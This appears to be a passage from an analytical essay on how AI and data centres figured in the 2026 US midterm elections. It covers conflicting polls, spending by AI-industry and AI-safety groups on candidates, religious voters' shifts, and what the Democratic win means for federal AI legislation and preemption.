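Democrats won Congress by a wide margin, with 256 House seats to the Republicans' 169 and 55 Senate seats to 44 by mid-November, according to *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale's advice to its clients. WilmerHale lists three AI concerns that candidates of both parties campaigned on: job losses, utility bills that people blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots. Candidates can discuss any of these in terms of dignity, but just as easily in terms of money and safety.

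The polls seem to contradict each other about how much any of this mattered.

| Poll | What it found |
|---|---|
| New York Times/Siena, September | Less than 1% of voters called AI or data centres the most important issue |
| Cygnal, after the election | 1% chose AI as what drove their vote, the lowest of any option |
| NBC exit poll | 56% said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor |
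| CBS exit poll | More than half said data centres were a major factor |

The first comes from Scanlon (2026), in *Washington Letter*, and the second from Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*. Gage (2026) gives the NBC figure in *The AI Factions*, a guide to political groups and their spending on AI. The last is from CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026).

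The results seem contradictory mostly because the polls asked different questions. The first two polls made people pick one issue, while the exit polls let them call an issue a major factor without ranking it above others. A voter who cared most about grocery prices but also disliked a nearby data centre would choose prices in Cygnal's poll and call data centres a major factor in NBC's. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) emphasized the exit polls and reported that a majority had called data centres a top issue, which is accurate only if "top issue" can include every issue a voter considers a major factor.

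Hashim (2026) has the more convincing reading in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*. He thinks AI played a role but didn't decide people's votes, except in certain local races and ballot measures. CBS News found that most Republicans opposed having a new data centre in their area and still voted for Republican candidates, which supports his view.

The clearest result of the election was in the local measures, where the side opposed to data centres won 40 of 41. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposed review requirement. These contests had no party labels, and Nathaniel Persily of Stanford Law School told a Newsweek panel that he saw little difference between Democratic and Republican areas, according to Mills. Conservatives can evidently vote against the AI industry when that doesn't mean voting for a Democrat.

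But voters complained about electricity, water and the environment, so they weren't necessarily voting about human dignity. Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, did hear focus group members call data centres "soulless" buildings where "nobody actually works". "Soulless" is about as close to the dignity framing as ordinary voters come without prompting, and "nobody actually works" is about jobs. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, heard voters say that the world was spinning faster and was less and less in their control, which is a feeling about human control that an off switch for an AI model wouldn't address.

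### Republicans on both sides of the AI money

The midterms didn't test the Republicans best known for arguing from dignity or human nature, because none of them was on the ballot for his office. DeSantis couldn't run for a third term in a row, and neither Cox nor Senator Josh Hawley was due for re-election.

Campaign groups spent heavily on other Republicans. Groups focused on AI spent $72.3 million in total, according to Gage. Groups on the industry's side spent $27.9 million of this, and groups that want more safety rules or less power for AI companies spent $44.4 million. Anthropic gave $40 million to the nonprofit arm of Public First, the largest safety network. Public First supports Democrats through one committee and Republicans through another, Defending Our Values.

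The name sounds like moral reframing, but Gage records the money and the results, not what the advertisements argued. Without reading the advertisements' scripts, we can't tell whether these candidates' races tested dignity language. In other races, AI money has often paid for advertisements that hardly mention AI.

Four Republicans backed by Defending Our Values lost: Carlos De La Cruz and Alex Mealer in Texas, Rhett Marques in Alabama, and Scott Singer in Florida. Senator Pete Ricketts won in Nebraska, a strongly Republican state. Among the Democrats backed by the same network, Manny Rutinel, Brian Poindexter, Bob Brooks and Scott Wiener all won. Hashim wrote the morning after the election that safety groups had "won big", which is true of the Democrats they backed.

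Republicans backed by the AI industry did no better. Leading the Future, a network that venture capitalists and OpenAI's president helped fund, backed Darline Graham in South Carolina, Aaron Flint in Montana and Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina, and lost all three of the competitive races that Gage counts. It also backed a Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, who beat Singer, the Republican backed by the safety movement, in Florida's 25th district. That result is easier to explain if voters chose by party than if they chose by AI policy.

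Opponents of AI cite Graham's defeat more than any other. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, ran advertisements calling her "Data Center Darline". Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reports that these presented Graham as a puppet of the president who cared more about his data centre than about the cost of living. Graham had also received millions of dollars in support from the industry. Andrews is a Democrat and her attack was about costs and corruption, so conservatives can learn little from it about how to talk to other conservatives.

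Newsweek also found that 13 of the first 15 House Republicans to lose had records it rated as favourable to AI. This would suggest that such records hurt them only if Republicans who kept their seats were less likely to have them. If 85% of all House Republicans had such records, you would expect about 13 of any 15 to have them. Newsweek's ratings put the average Republican in Congress on the favourable side on data centres.

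Campaigners' claims of success have the same problem. Two groups that attack AI-friendly candidates claimed to have defeated all eleven of their targets. Both groups targeted Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, so the eleven targets were ten people, nine of them Republicans in a very bad year for the party. Gage warns that the effect of the spending is hard to separate from the national swing against Republicans.

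In Fox News surveys, voters who weren't white evangelicals preferred Kamala Harris to Trump by 14 points in 2024 and Democratic House candidates to Republicans by 28 points in 2026. That shift is much larger than the average effect of about 1 point that Sarkar and Coppock's review found for religious messages, so an election result is poor evidence of whether such a message worked. If a Republican argued from the image of God, gained 1 point by it and still lost by 6, observers would conclude that the message had failed, though they would say it had succeeded if a Democrat had used the same words and won by 6.

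Mamo noted that Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, and Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, both became more sceptical of data centres as the election approached. Abbott lost and Shapiro won.

### Religious voters

White evangelicals' support for Republicans hardly changed between 2024 and 2026. *White Evangelical Support for Republicans Ticked Up Despite Blue Tsunami* (Mesa, 2026) reports that 82% of them backed Republican House candidates in the Fox News Voter Poll, compared with 79% who backed Trump in 2024, while exit polls put their Republican support at 82% in both years. Their support held even though their approval of Trump fell from 78% to 58% in Pew's surveys between January 2025 and autumn 2026.

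Ryan Burge, a scholar of religion and politics, told Mesa that Republican policies match what white evangelicals want on immigration, abortion, gay and transgender issues, and taxes. He also mentioned less government regulation, which may matter to campaigners for AI laws. None of the scholars Mesa interviewed gave AI as a reason for anyone's vote. Before the election, 81% of white evangelical voters told Pew that the economy was very important to them.

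The stable 82% makes it unlikely that AI pushed many evangelicals across party lines, but religious warnings about AI may still have influenced them. A woman who heard such a sermon and wanted strict rules on chatbots could have voted for a Republican who agreed with her or, if she cared more about abortion, for one who didn't. Evangelicals' share of voters fell to 17%, from 21% in Fox's 2024 survey. A few may have stayed at home because they were disappointed with Trump over AI, but midterm electorates usually differ from presidential ones, and evangelicals had many other reasons to be disappointed.

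Catholics moved more, from favouring Trump by 55% to 44% to splitting almost evenly in 2026, with 50% for Democrats and 49% for Republicans. Pope Leo's encyclical, which came out less than six months before the vote, probably doesn't explain the shift, because the Democratic share rose by 6 points among Catholics but by 10 points, from 68% to 78%, among voters with no religion. Scanlon (2026), in *Pew*, reported that Trump's approval among Catholics had dropped from 47% at the start of his term to 30% by October. Trump's public quarrel with Leo was over Iran. The Christian Century's *Catholics and 'nones' played key role in Democrats' historic victory* notes that Republicans lost ground among most major religious groups.

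No published exit poll asks religious voters about AI itself. Separate figures cover how religious voters voted and what all voters think of data centres. They show that Catholics swung and that most voters dislike data centres, but not whether the Catholics who swung are the ones who dislike data centres.

The most successful religious candidates of the year were Democrats. Adam Hamilton, the founder of one of the country's largest Methodist churches, won a Senate seat in Kansas, and James Talarico, a Presbyterian seminarian, won one in Texas. Burge (2026), in *Democratic candidates found God. But did their voters?*, doubts that this has closed the gap between the parties among religious voters, and says that electing pastors is the easy part. Hamilton's and Talarico's wins suggest that a candidate can talk about faith and win in a conservative state in a very good year for his party. They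 don't show that the candidates won because of their faith, or that the results had anything to do with AI.

### After the vote

The election did more to change the preemption dispute than two years of argument had. Rijo (2026) concluded in *Democrats win Congress* that the result had upended Republican plans to override state AI laws. Hashim expects Congress to pass a bill in early 2027 with compulsory testing, approval of the most powerful models, and narrower preemption than in earlier proposals. If Democrats end up with 56 senators, they would need only four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that most bills require, and then Trump's signature. Conservative campaigners could matter most in winning those four votes, because four senators are a much smaller audience than the Republican electorate, and some, like Hawley and Blackburn in 2025, may already agree.

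In Florida, the change came from within the Republican Party. The state House had left AI policy to the federal government, but its new speaker, Sam Garrison, told members in November that they should feel a sense of urgency about AI's dangers.
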